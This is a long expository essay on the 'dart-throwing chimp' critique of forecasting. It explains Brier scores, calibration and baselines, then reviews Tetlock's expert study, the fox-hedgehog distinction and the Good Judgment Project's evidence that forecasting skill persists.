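# The Dartboard Critique of Forecasting: Whether It Applies to Every Forecaster, and How to Tell Skill from Luck

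## What the dartboard critique claims and how to make it testable

The dartboard critique of forecasting is the claim that predictions about politics, economics and markets are close to random, so a forecaster with a good record has probably been lucky. Critics mostly aim it at experts. The evidence they cite most often comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania. He began collecting experts' predictions in the mid-1980s, checked them against events, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock later led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

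The popular version of the critique is a short comparison between experts and animals throwing darts. Scientific American wrote that Tetlock's 284 experts did little better than "a dart-throwing chimpanzee". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman went further in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, writing that people who study a subject for a living make "poorer predictions than dart-throwing monkeys", a passage that The New Atlantis used against economic experts. According to New Statesman, the British politician Michael Gove drew on Tetlock's book when he dismissed economists' warnings about Brexit.

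Tetlock called Gove's reading of the work "somewhat dangerous" in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. Tetlock and co-authors also complained in *Long range subjective probability* (2016) that reviewers "often exaggerated how poorly experts performed". But some of Tetlock's own writing lent support to such readings. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) described the average expert's forecasts as "only slightly more accurate than random guessing".

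### From the stock page to the chimp

The dartboard comparison came from finance. In 1973 the economist Burton Malkiel wrote in *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* that "a blindfolded monkey throwing darts at the stock listings" could pick a portfolio as good as the experts' choice, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). The fiftieth-anniversary edition, which ThinkAdvisor (2022) discussed with Malkiel, used a chimpanzee instead. The Wall Street Journal held such a contest, with staff members throwing darts at the paper's stock pages in place of monkeys. After six months they compared their stocks with those of four professionals, according to *Describing Data Numerically*, a chapter of a Macmillan statistics textbook.

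Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his dart-throwing chimp was a "metaphor" for a baseline, the score a system would get by producing forecasts at random. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* calls the phrase a flashier way of saying "random".

Malkiel's monkey and Tetlock's chimp also face different tasks, a difference people tend to overlook when they apply the slogan from one field to the other. Malkiel argued that share prices absorb information so fast that hardly anyone can profit from knowing more. A dart thrower buys at prices that informed traders have already set, and so benefits from their work. A chimp guessing at the next election gets no such help. An analyst can therefore know a great deal about companies and still fail to beat darts on the stock market, while failing to beat random guesses about elections is much stronger evidence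 that a forecaster knows little.

### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan packs together three claims, and different evidence would refute each of them.

The mildest version of the critique claims that the mean score of all forecasters in a field is no better than chance. A mean score clearly better than chance on a broad set of questions would refute it. To test this, a researcher has to score each person and then average the scores. Averaging everyone's probabilities into one crowd forecast and scoring that gives a better result, because individual errors partly cancel, as the mathematician Niall MacKay explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), so a crowd can forecast well even when its average member does not.

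A much stronger claim is that nobody beats chance. Tetlock calls the people who hold this view radical sceptics, and Collins (2016), in *Why prediction is pointless*, collects their arguments, some about the human mind and some about the world. One argument about the world uses a textbook equation for a deer population, in which next year's number depends on this year's: x(t+1) = βx(t)[1 − x(t)]. If β changes from 3.94 to 3.935, the population is on a quite different path after twenty-five years. This is a good reason to distrust a twenty-five-year forecast but little reason to distrust a short-term one, since the two paths stay almost identical for the first several years.

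A single forecaster who reliably beats chance refutes the claim that nobody can, but the tester has to name that forecaster before the outcomes are known. Slate Star Codex illustrates the objection with a thousand chimps throwing darts at a list of stocks. One of them will hit the next Google, and somebody will declare it a "superchimp". Picking out the best performer afterwards therefore doesn't show skill, because in a large enough group someone will do well by luck.

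The remaining claim is that some records look better than others only through luck. Vancouver Is Awesome's *Darts, jellybeans and expert opinions* repeats an example from the physicist Leonard Mlodinow. If 300 students each call ten coin tosses, their scores form a bell curve. The number of years out of ten in which each of 300 mutual fund managers beat the group average forms a very similar curve. This similarity suggests luck but doesn't prove it, since people's heights also form a bell curve. Skill would show up as a curve wider than coin tossing would produce, and as managers at the top staying there. About sixteen of the 300 students will call eight or more tosses correctly by luck, but they will average five on the next ten. Refuting the luck claim therefore takes two sets of questions, with the same people answering both.

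Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Imagine a hundred forecasters answering questions on which a chance baseline scores 0.25, where lower is better. Fifty of them score about 0.20 every year and the other fifty about 0.30. The mean is 0.25, so the average forecaster is no better than chance, but half of them beat chance year after year. Tetlock's experts were split in roughly this way. Gardner and Tetlock report that one group did worse than chance and another narrowly beat it. *Superforecasting* follows the chimp punch line with a warning that "averages can obscure", quoted in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*.

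In the opposite case, which gets less attention, all the forecasters in a field beat chance easily but differ from one another only by luck. This may happen when they all read the same good polls. Finding that this year's top election forecaster came first by luck would then not discredit election forecasting.

To be testable, each claim must also specify a set of questions and a time span. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that a researcher can make people look very bad by asking intractable questions, or very good by asking easy ones. Nobody can outguess a roulette wheel, for example. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's own study left out questions experts would have found "dumb", so a near-chance score on the rest cannot show that experts know nothing. In *How to Win at Forecasting* (2012), Tetlock said that political analysts find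 it very hard to do much better than chance beyond about one year, and he told an Edge (2015) class that at five years it is very hard for anyone. The critique is therefore strongest for distant events and gives less reason to dismiss forecasts about the next few months.

### Scoring a probability forecast

Testing the critique requires numerical forecasts. Someone who says that Greece "could" leave the eurozone hasn't made a testable claim, because "could" fits a probability of 1% as well as 99%. A probability forecast attaches a number to a question with a clear answer and a deadline. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that Greece leaves by the end of 2017.

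The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score. For each question, it squares the difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of these squares over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The following example scores an invented forecaster on four questions.

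| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 60% | No | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 20% | No | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.125 |

That is half the score of someone who says 50% every time, and most of it comes from one forecast, which gave 60% to an event that didn't happen. Four questions are far too few to conclude anything about the forecaster.

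Squaring the errors gives forecasters the best (lowest) expected score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), while saying 100% gives 0.30 and saying 50% gives 0.25. Some researchers double the score and some reverse its sign, so readers need to know which scale a published score uses before they can interpret it.

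### Two meanings of "chance"

A critic who says "no better than chance" could mean either of two quite different performances. MacKay shows the difference with an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil can win, draw or lose. The score is the sum of the squared errors for the three results, halved to keep it between 0 and 1. A forecaster who gives each result a probability of one third scores 0.33 whatever happens, which is half of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)². A forecaster who throws a dart at the three results and announces whichever it hits as a certainty scores 0 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.67.

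MacKay remarks that people sometimes call the shrugging forecaster the dart-throwing chimp, although the name arguably fits the dart thrower better. Kahneman's monkeys, who "distributed their choices evenly over the options", could be either shrugging forecasters or dart throwers.

The choice greatly affects what losing to the chimp proves. Suppose a pundit always names one of the three results as certain and is right 60% of the time. The pundit knows something, since a dart would be right only a third of the time. But the pundit scores 0.40, which is well ahead of the dart thrower and behind equal probabilities. With the same knowledge but less stated confidence, giving the favoured result 60% and each of the others 20%, the pundit would have scored 0.28 and beaten both. An expert can therefore lose to equal probabilities through overconfidence alone, so doing worse than a chimp doesn't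 prove that the expert knows nothing.

### Calibration, discrimination, reliability and regression to the mean

The pundit's problem was poor calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Tetlock said that when the political analysts in his early work were 80 or 90% confident, they were often right only 60 or 70% of the time.

Calibration can be judged only across many forecasts. Tetlock asks what would have happened if the election forecaster Nate Silver had given Barack Obama an 80% chance of winning in 2012 and Mitt Romney had won. Silver's credibility would have collapsed, even though an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. A sensible observer would have lowered their confidence in Silver somewhat and waited for more forecasts.

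Good calibration is not enough either. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster who says 80% before most wet days and 10% before most dry days shows discrimination.

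The luck claim calls for two further ideas, both about groups of forecasters. Reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two separate sets of questions. If those who do best on the odd-numbered questions of a tournament also do best on the even-numbered ones, reliability is close to 1. If the odd-numbered results give no clue to the even-numbered ones, it is close to 0, and the differences are luck. (MacKay uses the same word for calibration, a common source of confusion.)

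Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, because luck does not repeat. The winner among 300 forecasters this year will probably place lower next year, even with real skill, since coming first usually takes both skill and good luck. One champion's drop therefore does not prove that the win was luck. It is more informative to measure whether champions as a group fall all the way back to average or only part of the way.

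### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

Forecasters usually advertise a hit rate, the share of their predictions that came true, rather than a Brier score. A hit rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, the simple rule that the forecaster has to beat. If the predicted events happen 90% of the time, a person with no special insight can expect to get nine out of ten right by saying "yes" every time. On fair coin tosses, the same person would get nine or more right out of ten only about 1% of the time. Collins quotes a political example from Tetlock's book, in which a forecaster who knows little except that incumbents win 80% of the time should predict the incumbent. A pundit who did that in every race would be right four times in five.

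*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. That figure alone proves little, because always answering "no" would have done about as well if six in every seven questions had ended in "no". The comparison with a control group is more informative. The method did 60% better than the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone.

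The same forecasting record can look skilful against an easy baseline and ordinary against a harder one. MacKay won a tournament that the mathematics department at York ran on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. Giving each result a probability of one third would have scored 0.333, and using the historical frequencies of wins and draws would have scored 0.327. MacKay scored 0.298, about 11% better than equal thirds, while around half of the top fifteen to twenty players did worse than equal thirds. But the runner-up, who had submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds, finished only 0.002 behind. MacKay concludes that the win was probably luck.

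Scores from different sets of events cannot be compared directly. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09. Where it rains every other day, one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A score of 0.12 is therefore worse than the constant forecast in the drier place but much better than it in the wetter one.

### The order of work

Anyone judging a particular forecaster should therefore first find out which baseline is hard to beat in the field, how well ordinary forecasters do, and whether the differences between them last. The starting presumption depends on the field, and it should be very different for a record of stock picks than for a record of next-day rain forecasts.

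The next step is to assemble the forecaster's full record, including misses, and decide which predictions count before calculating any score. Anyone who selects predictions after seeing the outcomes can make even coin flips look like skill. The step after that is to compare the record with what luck alone would produce on the same questions, which depends heavily on how many questions there are. The last step is to decide how thoroughly to check the forecaster's next prediction before relying on it.

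## What Tetlock's study of experts found

Most arguments about the dartboard critique refer to Tetlock's study in *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends", according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). They were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience, Collins adds in a summary of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, they anonymously answered questions both within and outside their specialities. *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (2005) lists some of the questions, including whether Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power in a coup, whether apartheid would end without violence and whether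 Canada would break up. Many of the experts thought Canada would break up because they expected Quebec to secede.

Most questions had three possible outcomes. For example, a country's economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and a government could lose ground, hold its position or gain ground at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the three outcomes, so five points meant a probability of 50%.

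Gardner and Tetlock put the number of forecasts in the study at about 28,000, while Tschoegl and Armstrong put it at 82,361. The two totals almost certainly describe the same data. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) calls the 82,361 "probability estimates", and a question with three outcomes produces three of those. Dividing by three gives about 27,450 questions answered, or slightly more if a few questions had only two outcomes. The smaller total, roughly a hundred questions per expert, is the better guide to how much evidence there is, because an expert's probabilities for two of three outcomes determine the third.

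### The average expert against each baseline

Published accounts disagree about whether the experts beat the baseline of giving every outcome an equal probability, which Tetlock called the chimp. Gardner and Tetlock say that the average expert narrowly beat it. According to The New Yorker's review, quoted by Isegoria, the experts did worse than if they had given each outcome a 33% chance. The journalist Jonah Lehrer, introducing an interview with Tetlock, went further, writing that the pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time. In a later paper on long-range forecasting, Tetlock and colleagues deny that the book showed experts to be no better than "dart-tossing chimps".

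Much of the confusion comes from Tetlock's use of two scales, one for calibration and one for discrimination. The New Yorker's comparison used the calibration scale. Assigning equal probabilities to three outcomes is very hard to beat on that scale if each happens about a third of the time. An expert can have worse calibration than this and still know a good deal, like the overconfident football pundit who was right 60% of the time.

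The experts were overconfident. Events they said had little or no chance happened about 15% of the time, and events they called a sure thing failed to happen about 27% of the time, according to a review of *Superforecasting*.

These figures contain evidence that the experts knew something, though people usually quote them as proof that the experts were hopeless. If the experts had been guessing at random, their "impossible" and "certain" events would have happened equally often. Instead, the "certain" events happened about 73% of the time and the "impossible" ones about 15%, a nearly fivefold difference. This makes Lehrer's version hard to believe. These forecasts would also have beaten the chimp on accuracy. For events that happen 15% of the time, a forecaster who says 0% has an average squared error of 0.15, while one who says 33% has an error of 0.16. For events that happen 73% of the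 time, saying 100% gives 0.27 and saying 33% gives 0.35. The experts could have done better still by saying 15% and 73%, which would have reduced the errors to about 0.13 and 0.20.

Tetlock also tested psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who did much worse than the experts. Bryan Caplan pointed out in Econlib (2007) that the students lost to the chimp as well as to the experts, and complained that Tetlock made too little of this. The result counts against using the book to argue that the public should trust its own judgment over that of experts.

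Knowledge therefore helped, but only up to a point that most of the experts had already passed. Specialists predicted events in their own subject about as well as professionals from other fields did. This did not surprise Tschoegl and Armstrong. Armstrong had reviewed about a dozen small studies in 1980 and concluded that expertise beyond a low threshold adds no accuracy. In a passage that Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*, Tetlock put the threshold at about the level of an attentive newspaper reader. Bayesian Investor quotes Tetlock's line that expertise beyond a bare minimum "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence".

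Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did slightly worse than simple rules, such as always predicting no change or predicting that the recent rate of change would continue. Tetlock and colleagues mention that experts had trouble beating such rules on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. LeCompte gives one reason in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book of the same title. People gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did this more than outsiders.

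This result is more damaging than any comparison with the chimp. Nobody would pay for a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability, but anyone can predict "no change" in a few seconds, and an expert who cannot improve on that prediction has added nothing to the forecast.

Formal statistical models predicted more accurately than all the human forecasters and the simple rules. Tetlock used generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which estimate the next value of something like inflation from its own recent values and those of related quantities. Bayesian Investor fairly asks how anyone could turn the end of apartheid into a series of numbers for such a model. The models' success is easiest to accept for quantities with long statistical records. For those, it is also evidence that the events were not random, since no formula can predict random events better than chance.

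### Foxes and hedgehogs

The average expert scored near chance, but that average combined people who forecast quite differently. Tetlock found that style of thinking separated the better experts from the worse ones, while education, experience, political ideology and access to classified information did not. He called the two styles "fox" and "hedgehog", after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made famous: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing."

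Hedgehogs explained most events with one big idea. Some were socialists or free-market believers, while others expected environmental collapse or endless abundance. They tended to push their idea as far as it would go, and they often called things "certain" or "impossible". Foxes took ideas from many places, noticed evidence against their own view and often said "however". The two types were ends of a scale, and many experts fell between them.

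According to the extracts from *Superforecasting* in Life Itself, the hedgehogs did no better than random guessing, and did worse than it on their longer-range forecasts. The foxes beat random guessing by a small margin and only just beat rules such as predicting "no change".

Caution alone does not explain why the foxes did better. Someone who stays close to 50% will rarely be badly wrong, and will look well calibrated next to a person who keeps saying 100%. But staying close to 50% lowers discrimination, and the foxes were ahead on discrimination too.

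Foxes also learned more from their mistakes than hedgehogs did. Tetlock asked experts in advance how much they trusted their own view of a situation, and how likely an event would be if that view were right or wrong. He could then use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, to calculate how much they should change their minds. Suppose an expert is 60% confident in a theory that gives some event a 20% chance, while a rival theory gives it 80%. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall from 60% to about 27%. After a wrong forecast, foxes made on average 59% of the change required by the theorem, and hedgehogs made 19%. In this example, the fox's confidence would fall to about 41% and the hedgehog's to about 54%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

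When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs adjusted their beliefs by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%, according to LeCompte. Foxes therefore gave successes and failures about equal weight, while hedgehogs gave successes roughly four times the weight of failures. A hedgehog who was right half the time would have grown steadily more confident in the big idea.

Hedgehogs explained their poor scores by saying that they had nearly been right, that their timing was off, or that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the side of caution. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to test these explanations. Neither extra credit for bold forecasts that came true nor adjustments for question difficulty closed the gap with the foxes. Credit for near misses could close it, but only if the adjustments were implausibly large. Collins notes that almost nobody who asked for such credit wanted rivals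 to have it too. When the economist John Cochrane later defended hedgehogs, Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the book or a 2010 symposium had already dealt with each of his defences.

Averaging helped hedgehogs more than foxes. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', but it beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Extreme optimists and extreme pessimists make large errors in opposite directions, so averaging cancels much of the error. Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest that a client might consult four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, and average their forecasts.

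Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they considered many detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts to break the question of Quebec's future into such scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, who found it too easy to imagine how each scenario might come about. After the experts scaled their answers back to a total of 1, the foxes' accuracy had fallen to about the hedgehogs' level.

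The distinction between foxes and hedgehogs calls for some caution because, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, it "came out of the data". A researcher who tries enough ways of dividing 284 people will find one that separates good scores from bad ones by luck. But LeCompte reports that the foxes' advantage held for both short-term and long-term forecasts, and for both specialists and people outside their field. A lucky division would be unlikely to produce such consistent results, although all these comparisons involve the same people and the same period of history.

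The experts the public hears most are probably not a fair sample either. Tetlock found that experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. He told Knowledge at Wharton that this is because producers prefer a confident story. They would book a guest who predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia over one who thinks the status quo will probably last. Viewers may reasonably conclude that pundits are useless, but they learn little about the less exciting experts who are not booked.

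### Did Tetlock ask the wrong questions?

Caplan called the book "literally awesome" but thought it treated experts unfairly. He argued that Tetlock had avoided "dumb questions", whose answers seemed obvious to experts, and so had left out the matters on which they agree and are usually right. The study could therefore show that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not that they are overconfident about the core of their subject.

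The effect on a score can be large. Suppose experts and equal probabilities both score 0.33 on a hundred hard questions. Now add a hundred easy ones, on which the experts put nearly all their probability on the right answer. Equal probabilities still score 0.33, but the experts' score improves to about 0.17, although they know no more than before.

In 2007 Caplan added that the set of possible answers also helped the chimp. A random guesser choosing among three sensible bands for economic growth has a one in three chance of being right. If the question had asked for growth to the nearest half a percentage point, anywhere from a deep slump to an extraordinary boom, most random guesses would have been absurd, and the experts would have ignored nearly all the options.

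Both points are correct, and they seriously weaken the comparison with the chimp. They do much less to defend the experts against the comparison with a rule that always predicts "no change". On most of the obvious questions, everybody expects things to stay as they are, so the rule would get them right too. Collins similarly accepts that Caplan has a point about the chimp but holds that simple extrapolation is the proper baseline.

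Tetlock accepts that the choice of questions can bias the result in either direction. He and his colleagues say the textbook remedy is to draw questions at random from all those that matter, but they concede that nobody knows how to define that population. They suggest instead that each side of the dispute nominate hard but fair questions for the other.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Caplan's original post on Econlib that it was "a fine hypothesis" and someone should test it. A researcher could do so without much difficulty by asking experts which questions in their field have obvious answers, collecting probabilities for both those and the controversial ones, and scoring the two sets separately. If Caplan is right, events that experts call 99% certain on the obvious questions should happen about 99% of the time. Until somebody runs this test, Caplan's argument is a good reason to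 claim less from Tetlock's results, but it is not evidence that experts are accurate on the questions Tetlock left out.

### Accuracy and the time horizon

Most of the questions in the study had deadlines one, three or five years away. Tetlock and colleagues report that accuracy fell with longer deadlines for both specialists and generalists, and that how fast it fell depended on the region, period and subject. Hedgehogs forecasting in their own speciality were especially weak at long range. Some had argued that they would do better over longer periods because the big trends they saw would eventually prevail. But their ideas contradicted one another, so at most a few could have been right.

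According to LeCompte, experts who did well on short-term questions also tended to do well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their own field. This suggests that the differences between experts were not just luck. However, a person's short-term and long-term forecasts about the same country depend on the same events, so someone who correctly expected the Soviet Union to weaken could have done well on both through a single lucky guess. Success on unrelated subjects is harder to explain by one lucky guess.

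Tetlock had also put a few much longer-range questions to small groups in 1988 and 1997. The last of the twenty-five-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, first circulated in 2023) reports the results. The questions were about things that change slowly. Forecasters gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within five, ten or twenty-five years. The 1997 group did the same for changes in national borders, including secessions.

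The paper compares the forecasters with two simple rules. One always gives a probability of zero, meaning no change. The other gives every country on the list the same probability, equal to the frequency with which the event later happened. The second rule is a demanding baseline because no forecaster could have known that frequency in advance. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

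| Topic | Years ahead | "No change" | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

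Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons. Looking twenty-five years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage on borders, though both groups beat both rules. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

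In the nuclear forecasts, the specialists only tied with the rule of always predicting "no change" at five years, but they beat it at ten and twenty-five. Their forecasts became less accurate over longer periods, but the rule's accuracy fell much faster. Hardly any country on the list went nuclear within five years, so the specialists had almost no chance to be right where the rule was wrong. A longer horizon makes forecasting harder, but for slow-moving events it also gives knowledgeable forecasters more chances to beat the rule.

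These results come from very few people and events. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, four of them specialists, and thirty-four did in 1997, eleven of them specialists on nuclear weapons. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends heavily on having worried about those three. The lists also contained many easy cases of the kind Caplan wanted, which do little to show who knows more because almost everyone gets them right. On nuclear weapons, specialists were on the right side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts, and non-specialists in 94%.

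Luck could also have reversed part of the result. The 1997 group estimated the probability of nuclear war within ten years as well, and the nuclear specialists gave a lower average (5%) than the others (13%). No war came, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a war, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or the world was lucky.

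The long-range paper is therefore weak evidence that experts can generally forecast twenty-five years ahead. It is better evidence against the claim that nobody can ever do so on any subject, because one exception would disprove that claim.

Tetlock's main study is less relevant to forecasts about the next few months than its reputation suggests. Its shortest common deadline was a year away, and accuracy fell with distance, so a score averaged over one, three and five years will make the nearer forecasts look worse than they were. Someone who cites Tetlock's chimp to dismiss a three-month forecast is using evidence about a harder task. But a short deadline also makes predicting "no change" more accurate, because less can happen before it arrives, and Tetlock says that people expect too much change in the short term. A short-term forecaster may easily beat the chimp's equal probabilities and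 still do worse than someone who always predicts "no change". That makes "no change" a better baseline than the chimp for criticizing short-term forecasts.

### Which versions of the critique survive

The study gives qualified support to the claim that the average forecaster is no better than chance. The average expert was about as accurate as assigning equal probabilities to every outcome, but the questions had deadlines of one to five years, and Tetlock had chosen them partly because they were uncertain. The support is stronger if "chance" means any mindless rule, because the average expert was less accurate than simple extrapolation.

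Tetlock's results are evidence against the claim that nobody can beat chance. Foxes as a group beat chance modestly, and statistical models beat it by more. A determined sceptic can still object that Tetlock identified the foxes' advantage after looking at the data.

The study is also evidence against the claim that differences between forecasters are all luck, because the same people tended to do well across time horizons and subjects. It did not cleanly test forecasters on two separate sets of questions, but Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, did.

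## Whether the best forecasters stay the best

If forecasters' records differ only through luck, this year's leaders should be average next year. If skill played a part, they should keep some of their advantage, and we can work out how much from the reliability. The advantage can be measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. With a reliability of 0.65, a forecaster who beat the average by two standard deviations this year (enough for roughly the top 2%) should beat it by about 1.3 next year.

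The Good Judgment Project allowed researchers to test this with far more people than Tetlock's study of experts, and with much shorter deadlines.

### How the tournament worked

IARPA launched its tournament in 2011, after a National Academy of Sciences report urged US intelligence agencies to track how accurate their analysts' forecasts were. Five university-based groups competed to give the best probabilities for the same questions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a degree and took about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests before they started.

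*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, describes the first two years of IARPA's forecasting tournament. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick ones that would make their forecasters look good. Volunteers forecast, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011. The average question stayed open for 109 days. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, could revise their answers as often as they liked, and saw their Brier scores as questions closed.

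The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive training in probability or not. At the end of each year, it put the top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, in small elite teams.

Mellers and colleagues left the superforecasters out of their main analysis and studied 743 other people who had taken part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. On questions a few months ahead, the average volunteer clearly did better than random guessing. The mean Brier score was 0.15, against about 0.27 for giving every outcome an equal probability. On the average day, these forecasters were on the right side of 50% for 75% of their questions, compared with 47% for guessing.

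The researchers also picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed. Forecasters had attempted 15 of those questions on average. The best group stayed ahead over the remaining 174 questions, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. This meets the condition that a tester should name the good forecasters before the outcomes are known. However, the test doesn't isolate individual skill, because some of these people worked in teams or had received training, and kept those advantages throughout.

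### How strongly accuracy persisted

*Superforecasting* reports that, across all forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, accuracy in one year had a correlation of about 0.65 with accuracy in the next. It also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas only about 2% would have kept it if status depended on luck alone. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* repeats the 0.65 and 70% figures.

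The project's main paper on its elite, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row. With a correlation of 0.65, they should have lost about a third of their lead. Something probably offset that expected loss, and the obvious candidate is their promotion, after which they spent a year working with other keen and accurate people. The paper lists this enriched environment as one of four explanations, alongside ability, skill at the task and motivation, and calls superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created".

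The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a lone forecaster's record would hold up. It also does not show that the top 2% were the most skilled 2%, a doubt that the mathematician David Aldous has raised about picking top performers.

Better evidence comes from people who worked alone. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, analysed 515 solo forecasters from all four years of the project, who had attempted an average of 113 questions each. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, compared the scores on the two halves, and found a reliability of 0.74. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy*, had earlier repeated the random split fifty times on the same group and found a typical reliability of 0.75.

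A random split measures how consistent people are within one period, but somebody choosing a forecaster for next year needs to know whether accuracy lasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite lower correlations, of 0.37 and 0.44, between forecasters' leaderboard ranks in successive seasons. In the project's prediction markets, where people traded on outcomes and were scored by their earnings, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. Some of the drop probably comes from people losing interest or having less time. The scoring rules may also have lowered the correlations, since forecasters received a middling score for any question they skipped, which brings the ranks of good and bad forecasters closer together.

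IARPA later ran a second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which provides a replication with different people and questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein belonged to SAGE, one of its three research teams. SAGE ordered the questions by resolution date and compared each person's accuracy on the first half with their accuracy on the second. The correlation was 0.36 among 326 volunteers in 2018 and 0.54 among 547 people paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, in 2019.

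| Comparison | Forecasters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One year with the next | All Good Judgment Project forecasters | 0.65 |
| Leaderboard rank, season 2 with season 3 | Good Judgment Project | 0.37 |
| Leaderboard rank, season 3 with season 4 | Good Judgment Project | 0.44 |
| Two random halves of each person's questions | 515 who worked alone | 0.74 |
| Earlier with later questions, 2018 | 326 volunteers | 0.36 |
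| Earlier with later questions, 2019 | 547 paid workers | 0.54 |

The volunteers of 2018 had answered only about 14 questions each on average, while the paid workers had answered about 55. A score based on seven questions depends heavily on luck, which probably explains most of the gap between the two seasons. The paid workers were also very unlike the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. Only 11% had a bachelor's degree, and they had come for the money, so persistent differences in accuracy are evidently not limited to highly educated enthusiasts.

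### A track record against a test score

Forecasters with no record have to be judged on something else, such as test results, and SAGE measured how quickly a record becomes the better guide. Participants first took tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. The researchers then tried to predict each person's accuracy on later questions from the test results and the person's record so far. In both seasons, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the tests did once about 20 questions had resolved.

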